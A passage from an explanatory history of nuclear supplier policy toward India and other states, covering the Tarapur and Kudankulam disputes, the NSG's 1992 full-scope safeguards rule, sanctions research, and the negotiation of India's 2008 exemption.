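Russia, an NSG member, agreed in August 2000 to supply Tarapur with 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. It relied on the safety exception to justify the sale. This exception allows supply without full-scope safeguards when it is essential to the safe running of an existing, safeguarded facility. A State Department official said the deal "does not come close" to meeting that test (Wagner (2000), in *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord*).

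Russia reasoned that depriving a reactor of fuel could create a nuclear danger, which is hard to accept because a reactor that runs short of fuel can shut down. Its spent fuel would still need cooling, but new fuel wouldn't help with that. India would have lost electricity, which is an economic problem. If a fuel shortage counts as a danger, the exception covers any safeguarded reactor whose supplier has cut it off, and the rule no longer restricts fuel sales to such reactors.

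At an NSG meeting in December 2000, the "overwhelming majority" of the 39 members expressed strong concerns about Russia's plan to ship uranium fuel to Tarapur, according to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001). Russia shipped the fuel anyway. In February 2001 the United States called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments, but the NSG had no penalty to impose.

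The objections may have had a delayed effect. In December 2004 Alexander Rumyantsev, the head of Russia's atomic energy agency, said Russia would not continue supplying fuel because it adhered to the NSG. He defended the 2001 fuel as a safety measure, saying India had had none left. But in March 2006 Russia notified the group that it would use the safety exception again. In a briefing published by the Indian Embassy in Washington, an Indian spokesman was asked whether Russia could do this unilaterally or needed formal clearance, and replied that the notification was the answer.

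This time Russia sold 60 tonnes, and the first 20 to 25 tonnes had arrived by early April. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, according to an official of the company that runs Tarapur, the fuel would keep the plants going for five years, which is a long time for an emergency supply. At that rate, the similar delivery in 2001 would likely have lasted until about 2006, so Russia's refusal in 2004 probably did not keep the reactors short of fuel for long.

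Washington objected more mildly than it had in 2001. Its spokesman accepted that India needed fuel and said only that such deals should wait until India had taken steps it had promised, according to Rediff, an Indian news site. The United States was in an awkward position because in July 2005 it had promised to seek changes to its own laws and the NSG guidelines so that India could buy nuclear fuel. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2006) pointed out that India had asked the Americans for the Tarapur fuel first, and that American law still barred the sale.

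### Kudankulam

The dispute over Kudankulam, on India's southern coast, concerned two new reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, far larger than anything India could build. The Soviet Union had first offered a reactor of this size in 1979. Because India had lost its American fuel, it now wanted a guarantee of uninterrupted supply as well as a reactor. In November 1987 the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, proposed selling India an enrichment plant to allay its fears of another cut-off (Moody 1997, *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal*). The American cut-off had thus led the Soviet Union to offer India a plant that would be much more useful for making weapons than reactor fuel was.

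Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi signed the Kudankulam reactor deal in late 1988, with item-specific safeguards on the reactors and their fuel. When the NSG later made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, it exempted "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992". Russia said this grandfather clause covered Kudankulam.

The United States disagreed. A State Department official told Wagner that the two governments had reached only an understanding in 1988, with no official agreement and no payment. The official seems to have been wrong about the agreement, since Moody describes an installation agreement signed that November, and the IAEA's board had approved the safeguards in September.

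A better objection is that the project of the late 1990s differed from the one the leaders had signed. India had apparently abandoned the deal after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia's atomic energy ministry admitted that it was offering newer technology than in 1988. The Soviet Union had also promised to deliver finished plants, whereas India now expected to build them itself with Russian equipment. But the clause that Moody quotes sets only a cut-off date and doesn't limit how much an old contract may change. Under the clause, suppliers should also strive to apply full-scope safeguards to old contracts as early as possible, but Russia showed little sign of doing so. In May 1996 a Russian government resolution exempted all pre-1992 nuclear contracts from the new rule. The atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, openly gave the motive: "We must expand our exports".

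Construction reportedly began in March 2002. The grandfathering claim was more plausible than the safety claim. It was also worth more to India, because the two reactors would have over six times Tarapur's capacity and India would not have to open any other facility to inspection.

### What denial did to India

India wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but in 1996 it cut its target to 3,200 megawatts by 2004. At the end of 1996 it had 1,695. Its home-built reactors were small, mostly 220 megawatts, and therefore costly for the power they produced. It also had little uranium of its own and could not freely import more. *India's first large uranium deal*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that the shortage forced the country's reactors to run below full capacity.

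Heavy water was also scarce. Most Indian reactors needed it, and domestic plants produced very little at first. India imported some in return for promises to use the resulting plutonium peacefully. According to the Wisconsin Project, India also smuggled in Soviet, Chinese and Norwegian heavy water through a German broker between 1982 and 1987, and used it to make plutonium for weapons.

These facts support the view that denial slowed India down, but denial was not the only cause. Senior Indian officials told Moody that the shortfall in nuclear power came from a lack of money. Even at Kudankulam, where India had a willing seller, the two sides spent years negotiating the loan, disagreeing on points such as how much of it India should repay in hard currency.

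The other view is that denial made India self-reliant. Canada had built the first reactor in Rajasthan, and India used it as the model for its own reactors, which inspectors could not enter. The first of these began operating near Madras in 1984. India commissioned a reprocessing plant at Tarapur in 1982, and by 1986 it was enriching uranium on a pilot scale. It also opened several more heavy-water plants. In 1994, less than a decade after it had been smuggling heavy water, it won a contract to sell 100 tonnes to South Korea. By then, cutting off India's supply of heavy water would have had little effect.

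Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's atomic programme, presented a three-stage plan for self-sufficiency in 1954, well before other countries refused to supply India. Their refusals made the plan more urgent and strengthened officials who distrusted foreign suppliers, but many in government still preferred to import when they could. In 1987 Rajiv Gandhi's government put a supporter of imports, Malur Srinivasan, in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a leading advocate of home-built reactors resigned in protest. India also kept buying fuel for Tarapur for years after Rao had assured parliament that it had a tested alternative. Self-reliance was possible, but evidently expensive enough that India avoided it when another government would sell.

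The effect of fuel denial on India's weapons program is harder to judge. The plutonium for India's weapons came from research reactors, not from Tarapur's fuel. The larger of these reactors, Dhruva, started up in 1985 without inspectors, and India tested five more devices in May 1998. Denial may still have limited the arsenal, because power stations and weapons competed for the same scarce uranium. Nobody can say by how much, because we don't know how much uranium India would have put into weapons if fuel had been plentiful.

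Denying India fuel did not bring it into the NPT. India's target of 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power would have been about a tenth of its total generating capacity, so Tarapur's 320 megawatts were roughly 0.3% of that total. India would have had to give up its weapons option to secure fuel for the station through the treaty. That would probably not have been a good bargain even under a complete cut-off, and India never faced one for long because it found other suppliers.

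Some observers in the 1980s thought that pressure could still work if suppliers applied it together. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued that the United States had hardly used the controls attached to its exports, and that using them vigorously "in league with India's other nuclear suppliers" might still keep the programme peaceful. Joint pressure would have hurt most then, because India depended on imported fuel and heavy water. But France was selling India fuel at Washington's request, and the Soviet Union was offering reactors. By the time the suppliers agreed on a common condition in 1992, India was building its own reactors and making its own heavy water.

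## The 1992 rule, and why Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted inspection

In April 1992 the suppliers met in Warsaw and agreed to the condition that France and West Germany had refused in the 1970s. Several of them already applied it to their own exports. Strulak lists Canada as the first, in 1976, followed by Australia and Sweden in 1977, the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990.

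The eleven-year gap makes sense given the incentives of suppliers that had not yet adopted the rule. Each time a competitor adopted it, the remaining suppliers had fewer rivals for the business of countries that refused full inspection, so holding out became more profitable. A supplier therefore needed a reason other than trade to change its mind, and Germany's was probably embarrassment. Scandals in the late 1980s had exposed sensitive exports by German firms, one of which had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and the government was tightening its export laws.

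The national rules also differed from one another. British officials, whom Stewart quotes, thought that the terms "varied" and that implementation had been "patchy".

### Iraq, France and an easy agreement

At the 1990 NPT review conference, the committee responsible for safeguards called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. The call had little formal weight because the conference ended without an agreed declaration. But the committee included developing countries, and France had given their resentment as a reason for the suppliers not to meet at all.

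The Gulf War and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme explain the speed of the negotiations better than the decision to hold them. Stewart considers the discovery the main reason the group became active again, but twenty-six states met in The Hague in March 1991, days after the war ended, and UN inspectors didn't enter Iraq until May. Strulak remembers a common view on tightening controls forming towards the end of 1990. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, also denied that Iraq had suddenly alerted the suppliers to the problem, though he credited the war with the support that made early agreement possible.

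The inspectors found that Iraq had built electromagnetic separators of the type the United States used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and that it had a centrifuge facility in a Baghdad suburb, according to Paul (1996), in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*. Iraq had done this while a party to the NPT. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq decided to stay in the treaty and build at unmarked sites.

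Iraq had therefore already met the condition that the suppliers were about to adopt, and the rule would not have stopped it from buying anything. Inspectors were checking the material Iraq declared, and its weapons programme was elsewhere. The other agreement reached in Warsaw, on about 65 dual-use items, addressed how Iraq had equipped itself. The full-scope rule benefited from the same political mood, but it was aimed at countries that had not accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

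France had changed course by then. In March 1991 it told the others it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. That June it announced it would join the NPT, and it did so in August 1992. Stewart thinks the old Gaullist position made less sense after the Cold War and would have damaged French credibility on disarmament.

He adds that once France was in the treaty, the members could adopt the condition "without affecting trade with members of the group". Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the group belonged to the NPT and so already had full-scope safeguards, and the nuclear-weapon states were exempt. No member would have to open another facility to inspection or lose a supplier. The condition would never have restricted France's own purchases, since France had tested a bomb before 1967. Its accession mattered more because it could then hardly go on describing the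 treaty's inspections as an imposition.

The whole burden of the rule fell on countries that were not at the meeting. Before the group met in The Hague, Moscow's representative at the IAEA had told the British that it should reconvene only with a new membership that included major customers such as India, but his government was content with the existing members. If India had been a member, it would have blocked the full-scope rule, because the group decided by consensus.

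The suppliers were also giving up less business than they would have in 1975. Most countries with nuclear ambitions had joined the NPT. South Africa had joined in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had signed a full-scope safeguards agreement that December. Among countries with substantial nuclear programmes, the rule would turn away only India, Pakistan and Israel. Russia could keep its reactor deal with India because the rule exempted existing contracts.

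### Paragraph 4, clause by clause

Twenty-seven countries adopted the full-scope safeguards policy on 3 April 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's press statement (1992) applied it to "all significant, new nuclear exports" to non-nuclear-weapon states. The formal text appears in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). A year later in Lucerne, the group added the policy to paragraph 4 of its guidelines, which is reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007).

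Under paragraph 4(a), a supplier should transfer trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state "has brought into force" a full-scope agreement with the IAEA. Signing an agreement is not enough. Argentina and Brazil signed theirs in December 1991, but it took effect only in March 1994. For nearly two years after the Warsaw meeting, a supplier following the rule therefore could not ship them trigger-list goods under a new contract, apart from the safety exception. The clause doesn't mention the NPT, so a country that objects to the treaty can meet the condition through a separate agreement with the IAEA.

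By 2007 the clause also covered what happens if inspections stop, for example because the buyer has left the NPT. The buyer must promise to accept item-specific safeguards if its full-scope agreement ends. If the IAEA can no longer inspect at all, the two governments should work out their own verification, and a buyer that refuses should return the goods on request. A supplier would have trouble enforcing a return, since a reactor that has been running for ten years is hard to take back.

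Paragraph 4(b) makes an exception for sales "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". The text doesn't specify who decides this, so each supplier judges whether its own sale qualifies. The supplier should inform the others and "if appropriate" consult them, but it doesn't need their approval. Russia relied on this discretion when it sold fuel for Tarapur.

Paragraph 4(c) exempts deals drawn up by 3 April 1992 from the rule. The wording is stricter for buyers, whose safeguards agreement must be in force, than for suppliers, whose contract need only have been drawn up. For a country that joins the group later, the cutoff is the date it joined. This makes new suppliers easier to recruit, because they don't have to break existing promises to their customers. It also gives a supplier that is considering membership a reason to sign contracts with outsiders first.

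Sales exempt from the full-scope condition under 4(b) or 4(c) still need safeguards on the supplied items, and paragraph 4(d) sets the minimum. It refers to a 1973 IAEA document, under which safeguards last as long as those items, and the material made with them, remain in use. This addresses a weakness in older contracts such as Tarapur's, under which inspections were due to expire with the supply agreement.

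The guidelines are a minimum, because paragraph 4(e) lets each supplier add further conditions. Countries like the United States could therefore keep the stricter laws they already had. British officials called the resulting standard "reasonably high" and thought its greatest value might be the suppliers' public commitment to it.

The suppliers could not agree on anything stronger for enrichment and reprocessing plants than the old promise to "exercise restraint". Stewart notes that they kept discussing the question for most of the next two decades.

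In May 1995, the NPT parties met in New York, extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a set of principles, one of which made full-scope safeguards a precondition of new supply arrangements. The condition now had the political backing of more than 170 governments, most of which either bought nuclear goods or did not trade in them, so it was much harder to dismiss as a rule imposed by a group of sellers. The principle also went slightly further than paragraph 4(a) by requiring the buyer to make a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons.

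### Three countries that changed their minds

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had refused to join the NPT for two decades, and each had uninspected facilities that could produce weapons material. Between 1991 and 1998 they accepted full-scope safeguards and joined the treaty.

| | Signed full-scope agreement | Agreement in force | Joined NPT | Joined NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 13 December 1991 | 4 March 1994 | 10 February 1995 | 1994 |
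| Brazil | 13 December 1991 | 4 March 1994 | 18 September 1998 | 1996 |
| South Africa | 16 September 1991 | 16 September 1991 | 10 July 1991 | 1995 |

All three had signed before the Warsaw meeting, so the common rule cannot be why they signed. If suppliers persuaded them, it was through the earlier actions of individual governments.

Paul lists eleven cases between 1974 and 1990 in which a dispute over safeguards led to economic sanctions. The United States imposed them on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on Argentina and Brazil from 1978 to 1981, but none of the three accepted full-scope safeguards in those years. Paul counts only South Korea and Taiwan as clear successes, and a Canadian dispute with Japan and the European Community as a moderate one. The targets in these successful cases were all allies of the country applying the pressure.

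#### Argentina and Brazil

The early pressure on Argentina and Brazil seems to have made matters worse. Argentina began building an enrichment plant in secret in 1978, the year the United States made full-scope safeguards a legal condition of supply, and its officials later said they could no longer count on American fuel. Argentina revealed the plant in November 1983. Brazil had bought reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany under inspection, but its armed forces also started a secret, uninspected "parallel programme". American pressure on other suppliers in this period left a lasting grievance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), both countries worry less about slow disarmament by the nuclear powers than about rich countries restricting their access to nuclear technology.

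By 1990 Argentina and Brazil were both close to being able to make weapons material, and the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* judged that they could soon have produced it simply by spending more. Argentina had a pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, designed to extract 15 kg of plutonium a year, enough for two or three bombs. It suspended the project that March for lack of money. An older supply condition also still bound Argentina. The spent fuel for Ezeiza would have come from reactors built by German and Canadian firms, whose sales contracts required German or Canadian consent before Argentina could extract the plutonium.

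Relations between Argentina and Brazil had been improving for years. They had competed for influence in South America, and in the 1970s they quarrelled over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay upstream of Argentina. They settled that dispute in 1979, and in 1980 their presidents, both generals, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Dunlap, whose history covers both programmes, dates the first sustained effort at nuclear cooperation to nearly a decade before electoral democracy returned to either country, so democratisation cannot have started the process.

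Civilian rule probably did take the process further. Civilian presidents succeeded military rulers in both countries, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. The two countries did not automatically trust each other, and in 1986 the Brazilian press revealed deep shafts at Cachimbo, an air force base in the Amazon, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes the two presidents as taking "a leap of faith" when they could have spent more on competing. They issued five joint declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1988 and took each other to visit formerly secret plants.

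Civilian rule was less effective at controlling the parallel programme. According to Nuclear Engineering International, when Brazil's new civilian authorities investigated the country's nuclear activities, they cut back or rearranged parts of the German programme, which was under strict safeguards, but kept the secret parallel programme going. The 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes but didn't require anyone to admit inspectors.

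The steps up to 1988 gave the IAEA no new access. That changed under the next presidents, Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina. At Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990, they issued the *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, agreeing to set up a joint accounting system and to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA based on it. In July 1991 they signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's facilities. The *Agreement of 13 December 1991* between the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA then brought in international inspectors.

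Germany had adopted its full-scope condition earlier in 1990, and both countries would have found it hard to replace as a supplier. German firms had built one Argentine power reactor and were working on another there and on one in Brazil. The timing and the kind of step the two countries took are both consistent with pressure from suppliers. Improved relations can explain why Argentina and Brazil inspected each other, but not why they also accepted IAEA inspectors. The two neighbours had already come to trust each other, so the added reassurance was for outside suppliers and lenders.

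The case for German influence is still circumstantial. Collor had taken office in March 1990 with a plan to open the economy, and in September he went to Cachimbo to have the shaft sealed in front of the press. Paul attributes the change mainly to economics. Neither country faced a serious threat, and both civilian governments wanted to remove an obstacle to foreign investment and trade. This motive is hard to separate from supplier pressure, because many of the countries that could withhold nuclear goods were also home to the investors and banks that Argentina and Brazil wanted to attract.

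Brazil may also have been giving up a weapons option that few people in power wanted. Spektor (2015) found in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that some officers favoured building weapons one day but never gained much political support. The navy, which won control of the programme, argued against weapons because it wanted nuclear engines for submarines. The agreement with the IAEA allowed that plan to continue by providing special procedures for material used in naval propulsion.

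The suppliers most likely influenced how and when Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection, after the rivalry between the two countries had lost its purpose. It helped that they could meet the suppliers' condition without joining the NPT, which both governments had denounced as discriminatory. They could present inspection as an arrangement between equals that the IAEA had joined. Argentina entered the treaty only in 1995. Brazil followed in 1998, two years after joining the NSG, even though the group's chief purpose was to support the treaty.

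Membership later proved useful to Argentina and Brazil. In 2011 the suppliers tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing to require an Additional Protocol, which neither country had. The suppliers agreed to accept a regional system like the two countries' own as an alternative for the time being.

#### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It had six complete bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered an end to the programme, and his government dismantled the bombs in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect that September. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

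Denying supply had not prevented these programs. The United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, but South Africa enriched its own. In Paul's view, the sanctions had little effect while the government believed it faced a "total onslaught" from its enemies, and the NPT became acceptable only with the end of apartheid.

That last claim needs some care, because South Africa joined the treaty nearly three years before its first election open to all races. The government that disarmed still represented the white minority, although it had released Nelson Mandela and was repealing the apartheid laws. De Klerk emphasised the change in the country's security. A settlement signed in 1988 had provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, and the Soviet threat was fading. Critics suspected that he also didn't want to leave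 nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

South Africa's isolation probably influenced him too, since he wanted to restore ordinary diplomacy and trade. But apartheid had brought many kinds of sanctions, from an arms embargo to sporting bans, and access to nuclear goods was a small part of what the country stood to regain. The supply condition therefore probably played a minor role at most.

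### Miller's evidence on sanctions

These cases suggest that pressure has little effect until a country's other reasons for keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons have weakened. But all three countries resisted pressure for twenty years, so they are a poor sample for judging how well threats work. If the threat of losing trade or aid stops a government from starting a weapons programme, there will be no crisis or sanctions for historians to study.

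Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tried to measure this hidden effect. He compiled a data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, ran a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He argues that laws Congress passed in the late 1970s made the United States much more likely to punish a country for seeking a bomb. From then on, in his account, a government that depended on American trade, aid or military protection had to expect heavy losses if it started a programme. Governments that depended little on the United States could ignore the threat, so they were the ones that went ahead and faced sanctions.

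Miller developed the work into a book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which he discusses with Saunders, Coe and colleagues in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019). Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases. But after 1976, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even when Miller controlled for NPT membership. He reports that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s.

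The exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, also fit the argument. Sanctions can stop an existing programme if its government had underestimated how likely they were or how much harm they would do. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed the laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment. Both depended on the United States for their defence, and both gave way. The threat of sanctions was therefore most effective against dependent countries that had not yet started a programme, and it had some effect on dependent countries that had started one without expecting sanctions. It was weak against governments that had considered the likely harm and decided to accept it.

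Because of selection effects, the 14% understates the value of sanctions, but nobody can observe by how much, since there is no list of the countries that would have started a programme without the threat of sanctions. Miller has to infer their number from differences between dependent and independent countries, which also differ in other ways. In particular, a country with American troops on its soil has more to lose from American sanctions and also less need for its own bomb.

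The change over time helps with this problem. South Korea and Taiwan sought weapons in the early 1970s despite having American protection, so something must have changed afterwards. But the new laws were not the only change in that decade. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the suppliers published their guidelines in 1978. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that some of the statistical effect attributed to the American laws may be due to the treaty. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976. That is a fair reply, although six years is a short time to judge a treaty that many countries had yet to join.

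The design can also miss slow effects. In a count of episodes, the sanctions on Argentina from 1978 to 1981 are a failure if Argentina did not give in, even if the memory of them made a later government more willing to accept inspection in 1990.

Miller's findings are also hard to apply to nuclear suppliers, because he studied the threat of losing American support in general, which could include military aid and trade. A supplier that refuses to sell reactors threatens much less. Miller is "dubious" that export controls and safeguards work without sanctions behind them. He argues that the NSG cannot explain why restraint was concentrated among countries aligned with the United States, since other major suppliers, including the Soviet Union, followed the same guidelines.

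Threats also need a believable promise that the pressure will end if the country complies. Miller makes this point in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank. He cites Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 and whose government fell eight years later after a US-backed NATO air campaign. The full-scope condition has an advantage here because its terms are public and a country that meets them, as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did, becomes eligible to buy from every supplier in the group. Suppliers still don't have to sell, however, and they may add new conditions later.

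The strongest sign that supplier restraint had some effect is the sellers' own behaviour. Jayita Sarkar, another of the reviewers, argues that Washington struggled to control its European allies' nuclear exports through the 1970s and 1980s. Miller answers that those allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, and that he knows of no clear case of a European government doing so since. He credits much of this change to American pressure, along with the NSG. It came more than a decade before the Warsaw rule, when the suppliers had promised one another only to exercise restraint.

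## How the 2008 exemption for India was won

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued a joint statement in Washington. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law, and to ask other governments to change their rules, so that India could have "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. India would keep its weapons and stay outside the NPT.

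The United States was now proposing that every supplier should be free to sell India fuel and reactors, though only four years earlier it had accused Russia of breaking its commitments by selling fuel for Tarapur. The American and Indian governments needed approval from Congress, the IAEA's board, all 45 members of the NSG and, in practice, a majority in the Indian parliament. The process took until December 2008.

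### What the large suppliers wanted

The administration mainly wanted India as a partner that could help balance Chinese power, a motive that had little to do with nuclear policy. India was a large democracy with a fast-growing economy and a disputed border with China. American officials seldom stated this motive in public and spoke of a "strategic partnership" instead, but the timing supports this interpretation. Three weeks before the joint statement, the two governments had signed a new framework for military cooperation. The newspaper The Hindu, drawing on leaked American cables, reports that Washington saw this cooperation as central to the relationship and was also interested in India's large market for imported weapons.

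Reactor sales were a second motive. India's foreign secretary wrote in September 2008 that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity from American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had once hoped to have that much capacity in total by 2000. The administration also argued that inspectors would gain access to more of India's programme, and relied heavily on this argument with governments that cared about the NPT.

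Russia and France had more immediate sales in view. Russia had negotiated an agreement to build four more reactors if the NSG allowed it, and France hoped to build six. The grandfather clause covered only the first two Russian reactors at Kudankulam, and neither country could have justified the ten new ones as a safety measure. Britain had no reactor builder to rival theirs. A British minister, Burt (2010), later called Britain a "long-standing and strong supporter" of the exemption, for the sake of India's civil nuclear power. British diplomats also helped with the lobbying. One visited the Portuguese foreign ministry with an American colleague in August 2008, according to the US Embassy in Lisbon's *Portugal Supports Draft Exception Text for India* (2008). Britain probably also valued good relations with India and the United States.

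### What India offered to open

India and the United States agreed on a separation plan in March 2006. India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Older agreements already covered six of these, so the plan added eight. India also listed nine research facilities and three heavy-water plants as civilian, but described them as "safeguards-irrelevant".

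The other eight power reactors stayed closed to inspectors. India also kept inspectors out of its enrichment facilities, nearly all its reprocessing, the research reactors that had made its weapons plutonium, and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It left out some facilities merely because they stood on a larger site of strategic importance. The uninspected power reactors would keep supplying the public grid, so the plan did not really separate civilian from military work.

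Unlike a buyer under the 1992 rule, India chose which facilities to put under safeguards, and it would decide separately on each reactor it built later. Only safeguarded facilities could receive foreign supplies, so India had a reason to include the reactors it wanted to fuel from abroad. Anil Kakodkar, head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that India would classify a facility as civilian only if the facility benefited from full cooperation.

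### The Hyde Act

American law still required full-scope safeguards. The Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the President waive that requirement for India. He first had to certify seven things:

- India had provided a credible separation plan.
- The IAEA's board had approved a new safeguards agreement with India.
- India was making substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol.
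- India was actively supporting a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons.
- India was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
- India was securing its sensitive materials and technology, and adhering to the guidelines of the NSG and of a similar group for missiles.
- The NSG had agreed by consensus to exempt India.

None of these requirements limited India's arsenal or its production of plutonium, but the Act did keep a penalty for testing. If India exploded another device, American nuclear trade would stop unless the President intervened, and the United States would try to prevent other suppliers from filling the gap. In 1982, by contrast, it had helped another supplier take its place at Tarapur.

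The seventh requirement constrained the administration most. Russia had sold India fuel without the NSG's approval, but the Hyde Act barred the United States from doing the same, so any member could block American trade with India by withholding its consent.

### Singh stakes his government on the deal

The two governments settled the text of their cooperation agreement in July 2007. Singh's coalition depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other leftist parties that opposed closer relations with the United States. An Indian government can conclude international agreements without parliament's approval, but the Left Front threatened to bring down Singh's government if it went ahead. In November the Left Front allowed officials to negotiate with the IAEA on condition that the government bring the result back to a joint committee.

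The officials finished a draft in March 2008, and Singh spent months trying to win the leftists over. Bush would leave office the following January, and his administration warned Singh that time was running out. On 9 July, at India's request, the IAEA sent the draft to its board. The government had never shown it to the committee, and four parties withdrew their support the same day.

Singh won a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256, with 10 abstentions, after gaining the support of the previously hostile Samajwadi Party. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* describes an unruly session with allegations of bribery, in which six members let out of jail cast votes. The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, argued that the deal would cripple India's weapons programme and its freedom to test. This domestic opposition allowed Singh to say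 credibly that he could not accept foreign conditions, and American diplomats repeated this to other suppliers.

The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August. *IAEA/India* (2008), a leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna, reports that ten states had broader reservations about it. Ireland said it would have abstained if there had been a vote. Switzerland warned that the agreement and an NSG exemption together would mean the end of the non-proliferation regime as everyone knew it. A few unhappy governments could not have stopped the agreement at the board, which can decide by majority, but each of them could veto the exemption in the NSG.

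### The first meeting and the six

On 6 August the United States gave the NSG a draft exemption without conditions, as India had asked. The group held a special meeting in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had prepared a joint opening statement. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) published it in full in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. The six countries recognised India's need for energy and said that none of their amendments should hinder peaceful cooperation. They added that all the substantive amendments came from ideas already in UN resolutions, suppliers' own laws or existing supply agreements.

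New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, had explained his country's conditions to the American ambassador the day before the meeting. *New Zealand has Conditions for US-India Deal* (2008), by the US Embassy in Wellington, lists five. New Zealand wanted all suppliers to stop trading with India if it conducted another nuclear test, and wanted India to have to return fuel and equipment to any supplier if it ended safeguards unilaterally. It also wanted India to have an Additional Protocol before it could buy. Finally, it wanted suppliers to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and to review the whole arrangement, perhaps every two years.

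Goff accepted that India had been a better nuclear citizen than Pakistan. But he objected that other countries had given up nuclear programmes and signed the NPT, and India would now get the benefits without meeting the same criteria. He also suspected that France and Russia would put trade ahead of non-proliferation unless the group's rule restrained them. The embassy noted some less principled considerations: an election was close, Goff's party was badly behind in the polls, and India had recently frustrated him at world trade talks.

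Other governments besides the six also wanted changes. Governments offered more than fifty amendments on the first day, and Canada and Japan reportedly supported some changes. The news agency IPS reported that Sweden, Finland and Denmark were also coordinating amendments with New Zealand. The meeting ended without a decision.

The objectors could also point to the Hyde Act, which had already written the ban on trade after a test into American law. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, had urged the administration to seek the same condition from the NSG. The condition would have helped American firms by putting their French and Russian competitors under similar restrictions. The administration pressed India to accept some amendments after the August meeting, but Indian officials refused the ones that mattered most to them.

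Washington therefore turned to the six. On 28 August its ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, told their envoys that India felt betrayed and that the effort might collapse. Diplomats quoted in *NSG hawks deal blow to India US agreement*, a Reuters report in Dawn, said he complained about "non-proliferation bureaucrats" in Vienna and asked the six to make "a strategic and political choice", which meant that foreign ministers would have to overrule their arms-control specialists.

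### Mukherjee's statement

The suppliers met again on 4 September. Two days earlier, Berman had published answers that the State Department had wanted his committee to keep confidential. One was that American promises about fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should settle for less than the United States required for itself. By that night, American diplomats were telling the Indian delegation that the chances of an exemption looked poor.

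Germany, which chaired the group, had been urging India for about a month to issue a statement of its non-proliferation policies. *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan 2008) credits the idea to Viktor Elbling of the German foreign ministry. India worried that such a statement would become a condition. It first tried the idea in a private letter to the German foreign minister, who liked it and asked for something similar for every member. India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued the statement on 5 September.

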